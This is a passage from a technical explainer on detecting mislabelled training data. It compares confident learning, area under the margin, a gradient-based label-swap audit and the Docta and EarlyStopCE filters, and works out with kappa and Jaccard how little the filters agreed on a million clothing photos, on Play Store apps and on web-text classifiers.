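The four confident counts form the confident joint. Among the photographs labelled "sweater" that passed a threshold, 60 of 600, or 10%, look like cardigans. Confident learning applies this share to all 760 photographs labelled "sweater" and estimates that 76 of the labels are wrong. For "cardigan" the share is 90 of 200, or 45%, so it estimates that 108 of the 240 labels are wrong. It then marks the 76 photographs labelled "sweater" with the lowest sweater probability and the 108 labelled "cardigan" with the lowest cardigan probability. It marks 184 photographs in total, while the real number of errors is 200.

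Separate thresholds matter because a network trained on these labels seldom gives "cardigan" a high probability. If both thresholds were 0.80, a real cardigan with a cardigan probability of 0.60 would not count, and the estimate would be based on very few cardigans.

Like SimiFeat, confident learning ends by marking the lowest-scoring samples, up to a quota for each label. But its scores come from a classifier trained on the suspect labels.

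### Area under the margin

Geoff Pleiss and colleagues proposed a filter in 2020 that uses the whole course of training instead of a single moment. Kröber and colleagues later compared it with confident learning on satellite images. After each epoch it takes the network's raw score for the given label, $z_{\tilde{y}}$, and subtracts the highest score among the other classes. This difference is the margin. The area under the margin (AUM) is its average over $T$ epochs:

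$$\text{AUM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_{\tilde{y}}-\max_{k\neq\tilde{y}}z^{(t)}_{k}\Big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a cardigan labelled "sweater" has margins of −2, −2, 0.5 and 3 over four epochs, while a correctly labelled photograph of a sweater has 2, 3, 4 and 5. By the fourth epoch the network predicts both labels. The averages, about −0.1 and 3.5, still separate the two photographs because they include the epochs before the network fitted the wrong label.

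To decide how low an AUM must be for removal, the method picks some samples at random and labels them as a class that does not exist. With 12 garment types, it would move one photograph in 13 to an invented thirteenth type, making that type about as large as the others. These threshold samples are certainly mislabelled, so their AUMs show how a network treats an error. The cut-off is the AUM that 99% of them fall below, and the method marks every ordinary sample below it for removal. The threshold samples can't be judged while they carry the invented label, so the curator trains again with a different group of threshold samples.

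The number of marked samples therefore depends on the data, and no one has to guess the noise rate. But the invented errors are random, unlike many human errors. If many cardigans are labeled "sweater", the network can learn that confusion as a pattern, and their margins may rise above the cut-off.

### Auditing a network that has already fitted its errors

Each of these filters needs an early stop during training, several extra runs or a record of every epoch. A company that takes over a finished network and its training data may have none of these. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed the label-swap audit for this case in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

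For each sample the audit computes the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. It covers only weights in the last four blocks of the network. It drops the signs and divides each entry by the total:

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the gradient of sample $i$ under label $y$. The result, called the gradient allocation, records where in the network the sample calls for changes, but not how large they are. The audit then works as follows:

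1. Average the allocations of all samples with the same label $c$. Call this average $\mu_c$.
2. For each sample, find the other class $a$ whose average is most similar to the sample's allocation.
3. Recompute the allocation as if the sample had the label $a$.
4. Measure how well each of the two labels fits. If $s_i(y,c)$ is the cosine similarity between the allocation $q_i(y)$ and the average $\mu_c$, the fit of label $y$ is $m_i(y)=s_i(y,y)-\max_{c\neq y}s_i(y,c)$.
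5. Mark the sample if $m_i(a)$ is larger than $m_i(\tilde{y})$, and propose $a$ as the new label.

Step 5 compares two numbers for the same sample, so the curator doesn't have to choose a threshold.

The method still works after memorisation because dividing by the total cancels the factor $1-p_y$ in the gradient. When a network fits a wrong label and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and both the loss and the gradient become tiny. After the division, the resulting allocation depends on the picture and the label together. A cardigan labelled "sweater" combines the features of a cardigan with the error pattern of the label "sweater", so its allocation resembles neither the cardigans nor the sweaters. If the same picture were labelled "cardigan", its allocation would resemble those of the other cardigans.

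Li and colleagues tested the audit on two networks already trained on ImageNet. They trained these networks for 40 more epochs on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. They tested 22 combinations of network and noisy labels, with five runs of each. By the end, the networks had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels in the CIFAR sets. The next table shows the percentage of 5,000 training images that each method marked for one of the networks. The first column gives the true percentage of wrong labels among those images and whether people or a random process made the errors. The other columns give the percentage marked after 2 epochs, followed by the percentage marked after 40.

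| Wrong labels | Prediction differs from label | Feature margin | Neighbour vote | Label-swap audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, none | 1.1 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8.3, human | 9.1 → 0.0 | 9.1 → 0.4 | 9.0 → 0.9 | 9.2 → 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 16.5, human | 17.7 → 0.1 | 17.3 → 0.9 | 17.6 → 3.1 | 17.4 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20.3, random | 22.0 → 0.2 | 21.9 → 2.0 | 22.3 → 8.8 | 21.8 → 19.4 |
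| CIFAR-10, 39.4, human | 39.5 → 0.6 | 39.2 → 2.9 | 45.0 → 9.0 | 38.8 → 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 58.4, random | 61.0 → 1.9 | 59.7 → 5.9 | 84.9 → 25.0 | 59.2 → 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 8.8 → 0.0 | 9.0 → 0.0 | 10.0 → 0.0 | 9.0 → 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 41.3, human | 42.0 → 0.0 | 42.7 → 1.1 | 50.8 → 4.0 | 40.3 → 19.2 |

The feature margin marks an image if its embedding in the trained network is closer to the average embedding of another class than to that of its own class. The neighbour vote works as described earlier, with ten neighbours, but uses embeddings from the network being audited.

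After two epochs, the share of images whose prediction differs from their label is close to the true noise rate. After 40 epochs, that share is 0.6%, although 39.4% of the labels are wrong. The neighbour vote also becomes much less effective, because its embedding comes from a network that has learned the wrong labels and moved the mislabelled images towards the wrong class. SimiFeat avoids this by using an encoder that wasn't trained on the labels. Li and colleagues didn't compare the audit with SimiFeat, on the grounds that SimiFeat doesn't use the trained model.

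They also measured each score's AUC, which is the chance that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random right one. After 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the noisiest human labels, the audit had an AUC of 0.965 and the loss had 0.757. But the loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.980, so anyone who can save an early copy of the network has little need for the audit on such data.

A copy of the network can also be saved too early. On Food-101N, a version of the food set with labels from the web, the networks predicted only about 65% of their training labels after two epochs. The audit marked 33–36% of the images, although only 19.2% had wrong labels. More than half of the marked images were correctly labeled, but the networks hadn't learned them yet. EarlyStopCE may have the same problem on the clothing photographs, which are also web data, because it stops after one or two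 epochs.

### What the share of marked samples reveals

Li and colleagues point out that the share of marked samples, the noise rate $\rho$, the precision $P$ and the recall $R$ obey an identity:

$$\text{share marked}=\rho\,\frac{R}{P}$$

The formula holds because the share marked times $P$ and the noise rate times $R$ both equal the share of samples that are noisy and marked. The earlier detector marked 250 of 1,000 photographs, which matches the formula's result of $0.2\times0.75/0.6=0.25$.

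A detector can therefore mark about the right number of samples but many of the wrong ones. When Li and colleagues ran confident learning on Food-101N, it marked 19.8% of the images, close to the true noise rate of 19.2%. Its precision was only 46%, so more than half of the marked images were correctly labeled.

On fitted networks, the audit instead missed many label errors. But on CIFAR and Food-101, at least 93% of the images it marked were mislabeled on average, so the share it marked there is a lower bound on the noise rate. Precision was lower on Food-101N, at 74% and 79% for the two networks. On clean data, the audit marked at most 1% of the images.

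The audit is more likely to miss errors between similar classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into larger groups, such as kinds of tree, and 35% of the human labeling errors stay within a group. The audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of those that crossed groups. On a dataset of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong, it found 97% of the errors when the wrong label was a random species and 49% when it was a related species. Errors between sweaters and cardigans are presumably closer to the related-species case.

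The identity also shows the problem with a fixed quota. If a filter always marks 25% of the samples, its precision cannot exceed $\rho/0.25$. At a noise rate of 10%, even a perfect ranking gives only 40% precision, so the filter deletes three good samples for every two bad ones. At 40% noise, it finds at most 62.5% of the errors. On a clean dataset, it deletes a quarter of the good data. Human checkers judged 22.2% to 32.7% of the clothing labels wrong, depending on how they treated unclear cases, so 25% was a sensible quota there, but EarlyStopCE cannot determine whether a quota suits a dataset.

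### Retraining after removal

Li and colleagues then deleted the marked images and trained again with the same settings. As a control they deleted the same number at random. These are the results for one network, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Share removed | Wrong labels among those removed | Accuracy before | After removing marked images | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
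| CIFAR-10, 9.0% wrong, human | 5.2% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40.2% wrong, human | 29.8% | 97.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% wrong, random | 56.4% | 99.5% | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40.2% wrong, human | 20.6% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% |
| Food-101N, 18.4% wrong, web | 14.2% | 72.6% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, none wrong | 1.2% | – | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

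Removing the selected samples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, though the gain was small on the web labels. Random removal changed accuracy by −1.7 to +1.8 points.

For the same network, the researchers also tried deleting the highest-loss images and deleting those that confident learning marked. Average accuracy over 11 settings was 85.8% after removal by loss, 90.2% with the audit and 90.3% with confident learning. Confident learning deleted up to 2.8 times as many images as the audit, and 84.6% of the images it deleted were mislabeled, compared with 93.7% for the audit. It also needed four extra training runs, which took about 23 minutes, whereas auditing 5,000 images took 14 seconds. Confident learning was weak on errors between fixed pairs of similar classes. On CIFAR-100 with 39.9% of the labels moved to a similar class, its precision fell to 56%,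 while the audit's was 95%.

The audit did less well on text, with an average AUC of 0.723 over nine combinations of language model and dataset. Once the models had fitted the wrong samples, it usually marked between 1% and 12% of all samples, although nearly 40% were wrong.

### Good samples with high losses

Learning-centric filters cannot easily distinguish wrong labels from hard examples, because a network predicts both badly early in training. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) reports that 11.04% of the correctly labelled samples were hard examples in a set of food photographs with text, where half the labels were wrong. It defines hard examples as correctly labelled samples whose loss is above the median for the whole set. A curator who knew the noise rate and deleted the half with the highest loss would therefore lose about one in nine of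 the correctly labelled samples.

*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) takes the hardest 10%, 20% or 30% of each labelled class and checks whether the correct samples among them are over-represented among a filter's false positives. Its difficulty score is related to the filter's own score, so the test can show that a filter deletes hard samples, but not that their difficulty is the cause.

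Learning-centric curation harms rare classes most. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) trained Co-teaching on images of skin lesions with 20% of the labels wrong. In the most common class, good samples had much lower losses than mislabelled ones. In two of the rare classes, good samples had higher losses than most of the mislabelled samples in the whole set. A single loss threshold for all classes would remove many of these good samples before most of the mislabelled ones. Another method in the same benchmark, DISC, discarded every good sample of one rare class early in training.

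A strong pretrained encoder does not necessarily make it easier to tell clean samples from noisy ones by their loss. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on embeddings from DINOv2, a large image encoder, without changing the encoder. The loss distributions of clean and noisy samples overlapped by 53% to 61%, so for many samples the loss alone was not enough to tell whether the label was right.

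A filter that removes most wrong labels can still leave a poor training set. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares three ways of choosing a subset of CIFAR-10 to train on. Ranking by small loss gave the cleanest subset, with 0.05% wrong labels, but the lowest accuracy, 77.40%. AUM gave 0.1% wrong labels and 79.69% accuracy. A third method chose a subset with 7.2% wrong labels and reached 81.86%. The small-loss subset consisted of easy examples, and a network learns little from more images of a kind it already recognises. Mindermann and colleagues got a similar result when they trained only on samples that were easy for a separately trained network. This avoided most of the wrong labels, but accuracy was no better than with randomly chosen samples.

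## What happened when both were run on a million clothing images?

Liu and colleagues ran both filters to get a clean set of clothing photographs for an experiment on training a classifier when some classes are rare, not to compare the filters. They had enough photographs to throw away nearly half, so they deleted every one that either filter marked. They report the figures for the two filters in a few lines and do not comment on how little the filters agreed.

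### The photographs and the human check

A language model proposed colours, materials and patterns to use in the search phrases, and people reviewed them. Each garment type had ten colours, ten materials and ten patterns, and the phrases were used to search Google and Bing for images. The *ClothingADC Dataset* download page gives a total of 1,076,738 images, about 90 for each of the 12,000 subclasses.

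The 12 types are sweater, knitwear, hoodie, jacket, windbreaker, shirt, T-shirt, suit, dress, vest, shawl and underwear. In ordinary speech, a sweater is knitwear and a windbreaker is a kind of jacket, so some photographs have two defensible labels.

To estimate the noise rate, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 training photographs and bought three votes on each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a photograph with its garment type and chose "correct", "unsure" or "incorrect". The whole check cost $150, at five cents for every 20 photographs. The votes came out as follows:

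| Votes on a photograph | Share of the 20,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Three "correct" | 61.25% |
| Two "correct", one "unsure" | 6.10% |
| Two "correct", one "incorrect" | 10.50% |
| Any other combination | 22.15% |

The last row gives the noise rate by majority vote, 22.15%. Liu and colleagues call these photographs wrongly labelled, which is slightly too strong, since the row includes any photograph with one "correct" and two "unsure" votes. Adding the 10.50% on which one worker out of three objected gives 32.65%, the upper end of their published range. If a label counts as clean only when all three workers accept it, the noise rate is 38.75%, which is 1.75 times the majority-vote rate. Liu and colleagues use both rules, so it matters which one a given score is based on.

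The workers may also have been too lenient, because they saw the label before judging it, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to come up with a better one.

### What each filter removed

Docta, the data-centric filter, removed 26.36% of the images. EarlyStopCE, the learning-centric filter, removed 25%, using a pretrained network that Liu and colleagues trained for two more epochs on the noisy labels. Together the filters removed 45.15% of the images, including 6.21% that both removed.

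The 6.21% could in principle be a share of one removal set instead of a share of the whole dataset, but addition settles it:

$$26.36 + 25.00 - 6.21 = 45.15$$

Had it been a share of Docta's removal set, the overlap would have been only 1.64% of the dataset, and the two filters together would have removed 49.72%. (An appendix gives the overlap as 6.20%, presumably a rounding difference.) The four percentages fill in a complete table:

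| | EarlyStopCE removes | EarlyStopCE keeps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docta removes | 6.21% | 20.15% | 26.36% |
| Docta keeps | 18.79% | 54.85% | 73.64% |
| Total | 25.00% | 75.00% | 100% |

After the deletions, 562,263 photographs remained. If that is 54.85% of the starting set, the filters ran on about 1,025,000 photographs, and Liu and colleagues presumably held out the rest of the dataset for validation and testing. Docta alone removed about 207,000 photographs, EarlyStopCE alone removed about 193,000, and the two filters removed about 64,000 in common.

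### How much agreement is that?

Liu and colleagues report only the four percentages. The measures of agreement below follow from them by arithmetic.

An overlap of 6.21% means little until one knows what two unrelated filters would produce. If a filter deletes 26.36% of the photographs and another deletes 25% without regard to the first, they will both delete some photographs by coincidence. This chance overlap is the product of the two removal rates:

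$$0.2636 \times 0.25 = 0.0659$$

The photographs that both Docta and EarlyStopCE selected for removal made up 6.21% of the dataset, slightly less than the 6.59% expected if the two filters had chosen independently. EarlyStopCE was slightly less likely to remove a photograph that Docta had marked (23.6%) than one that Docta had passed (25.5%).

The Jaccard index compares the overlap with everything that either filter removed. For removal sets $A$ and $B$ it is

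$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6.21}{45.15} \approx 0.14$$

The Jaccard index is 0 when two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Fewer than one in seven of the deleted photographs were removed by both filters. The index does not correct for chance, though, and two independent filters with these removal rates would have an index of 0.15.

Cohen's kappa does make that correction. It starts from the observed agreement $p_o$, the share of photographs on which the two filters made the same decision, whether to delete or to keep. Here that is 6.21% + 54.85% = 61.06%, which sounds respectable. But most photographs survive either filter, so the filters would often agree to keep a photograph even if both chose at random. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is

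$$p_e = 0.2636 \times 0.25 + 0.7364 \times 0.75 = 0.6182$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.6106 - 0.6182}{1 - 0.6182} \approx -0.02$$

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. At these removal rates, kappa could have ranged from −0.35, if the two removed sets had no photographs in common, to 0.96, if Docta had also removed every photograph that EarlyStopCE removed. The actual value is almost exactly 0.

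The shortfall is small but too large to be sampling error. If two filters with these removal rates chose at random among 1,025,000 photographs, the overlap would vary around 6.59% with a standard deviation of about 0.02 percentage points. The observed overlap is 0.38 points lower, or about 20 standard deviations. That calculation overstates the significance because it treats every photograph as a separate draw, and many pictures in this set turned up under several queries. Even if the photographs came in groups of ten copies that each filter always treated alike, the gap would still be about six standard deviations.

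The minus sign deserves little weight, because the overlap was only about 3,900 photographs below chance and Liu and colleagues report a single run. A network trained for two epochs from a different random start would delete a somewhat different 25%, and nobody knows how much the overlap would change. The safe reading is that the two filters agreed no more than chance would predict.

### Scoring detectors against the human votes

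Liu and colleagues also tested four detectors on the 20,000 checked photographs, running each once with its default settings. The four included SimiFeat, the method behind Docta's noise detector, but not EarlyStopCE, so only one of the two methods that disagreed has a score.

| Detector | How it works | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimiFeat | Ranks labels by agreement with 10 neighbours, using CLIP embeddings | 0.572 |
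| CORES | Trains a network with an adjusted loss and screens samples by that loss | 0.479 |
| Confident learning | Compares a trained network's probabilities with the labels | 0.435 |
| Deep k-NN | Compares each label with those of 100 neighbours | 0.399 |

SimiFeat wins clearly, but the scores are harder to read than they look. The benchmark uses the strictest rule, under which any photograph without three "correct" votes is noisy. That makes 38.75% of the set noisy, and a detector that marked every photograph would have a precision of 0.3875 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of

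$$\frac{2 \times 0.3875 \times 1}{0.3875 + 1} \approx 0.56$$

Only SimiFeat beats that, by about 0.01.

The other three may still be useful, because F1 depends heavily on how many samples a detector marks. A detector that marked half of the photographs at random would score about 0.44, close to confident learning's result, and so would one that marked only 11% of the photographs, all correctly. A curator would want only the second. Liu and colleagues do not report precision, recall or the number of marked samples.

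If SimiFeat marked 26.36% of the checked photographs, as Docta did on the full dataset, its F1 score of 0.572 corresponds to a precision of about 71% and a recall of about 48%. Random marking would have had a precision of 39%, so by this rough estimate SimiFeat was much better than random, even though its F1 score is only slightly higher than it would be if every photograph were marked.

Clothing images are hard for detectors in general. Pickler and colleagues tested learning-centric detectors on Clothing1M, the older set of a million clothing photographs. They put its noise rate at 38.26%, nearly the same as under the strict rule here, and made every detector mark exactly that share of the data, so precision, recall and F1 were equal. Their best method averages the network's probabilities over all epochs, then compares the given label with the most probable other label. It missed 28.38%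 of the errors, for an F1 score of 0.72. Ranking by the loss in the last epoch missed 32.26%, and eight versions of confident learning missed between 33% and 43%.

Those scores are well above the ones on Liu and colleagues' photographs. Part of the reason must be that Pickler and colleagues gave their detectors the true noise rate, which a curator would not have. The strict rule probably matters too, because one hesitant worker out of three is enough to make a photograph "noisy", and such a photograph may contain nothing for a detector to find.

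### How far the noise fell

Liu and colleagues also report that, judged by the majority vote, their data-centric filter cut the noise rate from 22.2% to 10.7% and matched the human checkers' decisions 79% of the time.

Docta agreed with the human majority vote on 79% of the photographs, but a filter that deleted nothing would have agreed on 77.8%, because that many labels were correct. Kappa is a better measure because it accounts for chance agreement, and it is about 0.43 for Docta against the human majority. Docta therefore agreed moderately well with people, but no more than chance would predict with the other filter.

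The fall in noise also shows roughly what Docta deleted. Take 1,000 photographs, 222 of them noisy. Docta deletes 264 and keeps 736. If 10.7% of those kept are noisy, that is 79 photographs, so the other 143 noisy ones must be among the deleted. The remaining 121 deletions were photographs whose labels people accepted. Precision is then 54% and recall 64%, with a false-positive rate of about 16%. (These counts imply 80% agreement with the checkers, against the reported 79%, so the published figures fit together reasonably well.)

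EarlyStopCE deleted another 188 of the 736 photographs that Docta kept, but only 79 of the 736 were noisy. Even if it caught all 79, the other 109 deletions (58%) were photographs with acceptable labels. The calculation for the two filters together doesn't need an estimate of Docta's precision. They deleted 45.15% of the data, and the majority vote counted 22.15% as noisy, so at least half of the deleted photographs had labels that most checkers accepted. Under the strictest rule, the minimum drops to one in seven.

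Losing this many images mattered little to Liu and colleagues, because the largest imbalanced training set they later built had 191,181 photographs, about a third of what remained. Deleting 4,500 scans from a medical dataset of 10,000 would be a more serious loss.

Given the same counts, the chance-level overlap looks odd. If half of the 250 photographs that EarlyStopCE deleted were noisy, and its mistakes were unrelated to Docta's, Docta would have caught 64% of the 125 noisy ones and wrongly deleted 16% of the 125 good ones. The two filters would then have shared about 100 deletions per 1,000 photographs, but they shared only 62. If their mistakes were unrelated, an overlap that small would mean that only about 48 of EarlyStopCE's 250 deletions were noisy, fewer than the 56 or so expected from random deletion.

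So either EarlyStopCE found label errors no better than a random draw, or the filters tended to pick different photographs even among those with the same kind of label. The first is possible, particularly if EarlyStopCE recorded the highest of the 12 probabilities and ignored the given label, as one reading of its pseudocode suggests. But a filter that ranks by loss can work on clothing images. Pickler and colleagues tested last-epoch loss on Clothing1M and got a precision of 68%, against 38% for random marking.

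### What nobody measured

Liu and colleagues could have settled this with data they already had, because each of the 20,000 checked photographs has three human votes. If those photographs are typical of the dataset, about 1,240 of them failed both filters, 4,030 failed only Docta and 3,760 failed only EarlyStopCE. Counting the "incorrect" votes in each group would show which filter was finding real errors and whether the photographs that failed both were mislabeled most often, but they don't report this count.

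Outsiders can't easily calculate the error rates from the published data. According to *ClothingADC Dataset*, each record has an identifier, the image, and its class, colour, material and pattern. The listed fields don't include the human votes or show which filter removed a photograph. An outsider would have to run both filters again and buy new votes, although the votes would cost only $150 at the original prices.

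The effect of each method's cleaning on a trained classifier is also unknown, because Liu and colleagues did not train on the set cleaned by Docta alone or the set cleaned by EarlyStopCE alone. They trained networks on the full noisy set and tested them on 20,000 photographs that people had picked out as good matches for their descriptions. Ordinary training reached 74.76% accuracy. The best noise-robust method, label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability to the other classes, reached 81.94%.

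They trained on photographs that had passed both filters only after making some classes up to 100 times rarer than others. At the mildest imbalance, a factor of ten, ordinary training reached 57.80%. That is far below 74.76%, but the difference can't be used to judge the filters, because those networks saw less than a fifth as many photographs, with very uneven classes and a different learning rate.

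## Do the two kinds of filter agree more on other data?

The two kinds of filter agree more on the one other dataset with a direct comparison. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran both kinds on the same 870,514 Google Play apps, and the two marked the same app nearly twice as often as expected by chance. Few researchers publish such overlap counts. Most of the remaining evidence comes from web text, where filters don't divide neatly into data-centric and learning-centric, so it is only an analogy.

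### Phone apps

Each app's label records whether it was still in the store when researchers checked a second time. The 56.1% that had gone are labelled "removed", and the rest "stable". The labels are meant for training a model to predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules, but they are unreliable for this. A game is labelled "removed" even if its developer lost interest and withdrew it, and a spam app that Google hasn't caught yet is labelled "stable".

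Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used two data-centric detectors, the neighbour vote with five neighbours and Isolation Forest set to mark 5% of the apps within each label. Their learning-centric detector was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which made out-of-fold predictions, as confident learning does, and marked an app if the prediction differed from the label.

The neighbour vote marked 232,125 apps (26.7%), out-of-fold prediction marked 264,694 (30.4%) and Isolation Forest marked 43,527 (5.0%). The neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction shared 129,284 apps, or 14.9% of the dataset. If they had chosen independently, they would have shared

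$$870{,}514 \times 0.267 \times 0.304 \approx 70{,}600$$

apps, or 8.1%. The actual overlap is 1.8 times that, and Cohen's kappa is 0.33, compared with −0.02 for the clothing photographs. The Jaccard index is 0.35, where chance would give 0.17.

The study tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 neighbours for the vote but doesn't report which setting produced the figure of 129,284. With five neighbours, the three detectors together marked 392,954 apps, and all three agreed on 7,598. Those totals require the neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction to share between 103,865 and 139,794 apps. The published figure is in that range, so it is consistent with five neighbours, and even the lowest possible overlap is about 1.5 times what chance would produce.

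Both detectors marked stable apps more often than removed ones, which raises the overlap a little even without agreement about individual apps. Calculating the overlap expected by chance separately for each label gives about 73,900 apps instead of 70,600, so this tendency explains only a small part of the excess.

If 129,284 is the right figure for five neighbours, 41.6% of the apps that Isolation Forest marked were also marked by at least one of the other two detectors. Among all apps the share was 42.2%. Isolation Forest's choices were therefore about as unrelated to theirs as the two filters' choices were on the clothing photographs. Isolation Forest is data-centric, like the neighbour vote, but this did not make the two agree more, which suggests that the division into two families doesn't predict agreement very well.

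All three detectors agreed on 7,598 apps (0.87% of the data), 2.2 times the roughly 3,500 expected if their selections were independent. Nearly all the excess comes from agreement between the neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction. When the researchers raised Isolation Forest's share to 20%, the three agreed on 27,975 apps, again about twice the number expected by chance.

### Removing the marked apps

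Dobles Montalvan and colleagues then deleted the marked apps from a training set of 609,359 apps and retrained the model that predicts removals, an ensemble of 11 classifiers built from decision trees. They tested it on 261,155 other apps. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen removed app above a randomly chosen stable one.

| Apps deleted from the training set | Number deleted | AUC | Change |
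| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.7908 | – |
| Marked by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 | −0.0009 |
| Marked by Isolation Forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | −0.0026 |
| Marked by the neighbour vote | 162,690 | 0.7852 | −0.0056 |
| Marked by any of the three | 275,254 | 0.7690 | −0.0218 |
| Marked by out-of-fold prediction | 185,451 | 0.7681 | −0.0227 |

No deletion helped. A single model trained on the whole set gave the same pattern, with losses from 0.0003 to 0.0232. Swapping the apps' labels instead of deleting the apps didn't help either. Doing this to the apps that all three detectors had marked changed AUC by −0.0006. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be noise.

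Having less data does not fully explain the larger losses. Without any deletions, the ensemble reached an AUC of 0.7851 from balanced samples of only 5,000 apps and 0.7941 from samples of 100,000, so losing 185,451 apps at random should have lowered the AUC very little. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest that out-of-fold prediction marked many difficult apps that the model needs to place the boundary between the two labels. A linear classifier also misclassifies apps when the true pattern is not linear, even if their labels are correct.

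The test labels also come from the same two visits to the store and contain the same kinds of error. A model trained on cleaned data is marked wrong when it correctly recognises an uncaught spam app, while a model trained on uncleaned data may even gain points by learning and repeating the pattern of the errors. The experiment therefore shows that cleaning made the model worse at predicting the recorded labels, but it can't show whether cleaning made the model better at predicting what Google does.

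### Were the marked apps mislabelled?

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained models only on marked apps and tested them on the ordinary test set. An AUC below 0.5 means a model ranks apps in the wrong order more often than not.

| Training data | Apps | Test AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked by out-of-fold prediction | 106,076 | 0.243 |
| Marked by all three detectors | 3,021 | 0.252 |
| Marked by the neighbour vote | 93,325 | 0.364 |
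| Marked by Isolation Forest | 17,392 | 0.604 |
| All available apps | 348,248 | 0.803 |

The researchers treat the low figures as their strongest evidence of systematic label errors, though they note that the figures don't prove any particular label wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because out-of-fold prediction marks the apps whose labels contradict their features, and a model trained only on those apps will learn the contradiction even if every label is correct. The same applies to the neighbour vote, to a lesser degree. Isolation Forest doesn't select apps for conflicts between label and features, and training on the apps it marked gave an AUC above 0.5.

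A comparison of the apps' characteristics has the same weakness. Among the 129,284 apps that both the neighbour vote and out-of-fold prediction marked, those labelled "stable" had gone an average of 580 days without an update, compared with 257 for unmarked stable apps. Those labelled "removed" had been updated much more recently than other removed apps. Each group resembles the opposite class, but the detectors select apps for that resemblance.

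Better evidence comes from two security tools that examine the apps themselves. VirusTotal runs each app through many antivirus engines, and Quark Engine rates how risky its code is. The strictest comparison covers 19,027 apps that Google removed, that at least five engines flagged as malicious, and that Quark Engine rated at least a moderate risk. Google probably had good reason to remove these apps, so a detector of wrong labels should mark few of them as mislabeled.

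Out-of-fold prediction marked 13.9% of these apps, against 24.0% of all removed apps. The neighbour vote marked 14.1% and 22.1%, and Isolation Forest 4.6% and 5.0%. Apps that all three marked were the most underrepresented among the confirmed cases, at 0.43 times their usual rate. This supports the idea that agreement between detectors picks out the more doubtful labels. But malicious apps may also just have features typical of removed apps, in which case any detector that compares labels with features would tend to leave them unmarked. For the stable apps, the tools gave no useful signal once the researchers allowed for the apps' age.

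### A filter against human reviewers

Detectors can agree with people much more than with each other. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares several learning-centric filters with a human review of 40,000 scanned pages, in which the reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8%. One filter uses the same principle as out-of-fold prediction and marks every page whose predicted category differs from its label. Depending on the model, 38.3% to 53.3% of the pages it marked were among those the reviewers had found, which is 3.2 to 4.5 times the 11.8% expected from random marking. However, it found only 23.5% to 38.4% of the reviewers' cases, and confident learning with its default settings found less than a quarter of them.

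### Two classifiers on web text

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they select web pages for training. The pages have no labels that could be wrong, so the filters try to remove low-quality text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared two widely used quality classifiers on one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Penedo and colleagues trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier to rate how educational a page is, using pages that a large language model had scored. The DCLM classifier learned to recognise pages that resemble its examples of good text, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Both learned from outside examples rather than from the collection they filter. Comparing them therefore shows how far two reasonable filters can differ when they have different standards, but it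 doesn't test data-centric against learning-centric curation.

| Pages rated high quality by | Number | Share of all pages kept by either |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

For each classifier, Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 websites that supplied the most selected pages, and only 368 sites were on both lists. Britannica and NASA were in the top 20 only for FineWeb-Edu, while LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site were in the top 20 only for DCLM.

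The filters here agree no less than those for the clothing photographs, although their overlap is lower (10.1% against 14%, measured in the same way). They keep so few pages that two unrelated filters would rarely keep the same one. Su and colleagues don't give the total number of pages in the snapshot, but they report that the two classifiers rated about 8% and 11% of tokens (words or parts of words) as high quality across 13 snapshots. If the shares of pages are similar, the snapshot had very roughly 65 million pages. Independent classifiers would then have shared about 580,000 of them, and the actual overlap was twice that. The overlap would be above chance for any total over about 33 million pages.

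### The same filters can agree on 10% or 84%

The 10.1% is the overlap among the pages that the classifiers kept, while the overlap for the clothing photographs and the apps is among the samples that the filters removed. This difference matters a great deal when filters delete most of the data.

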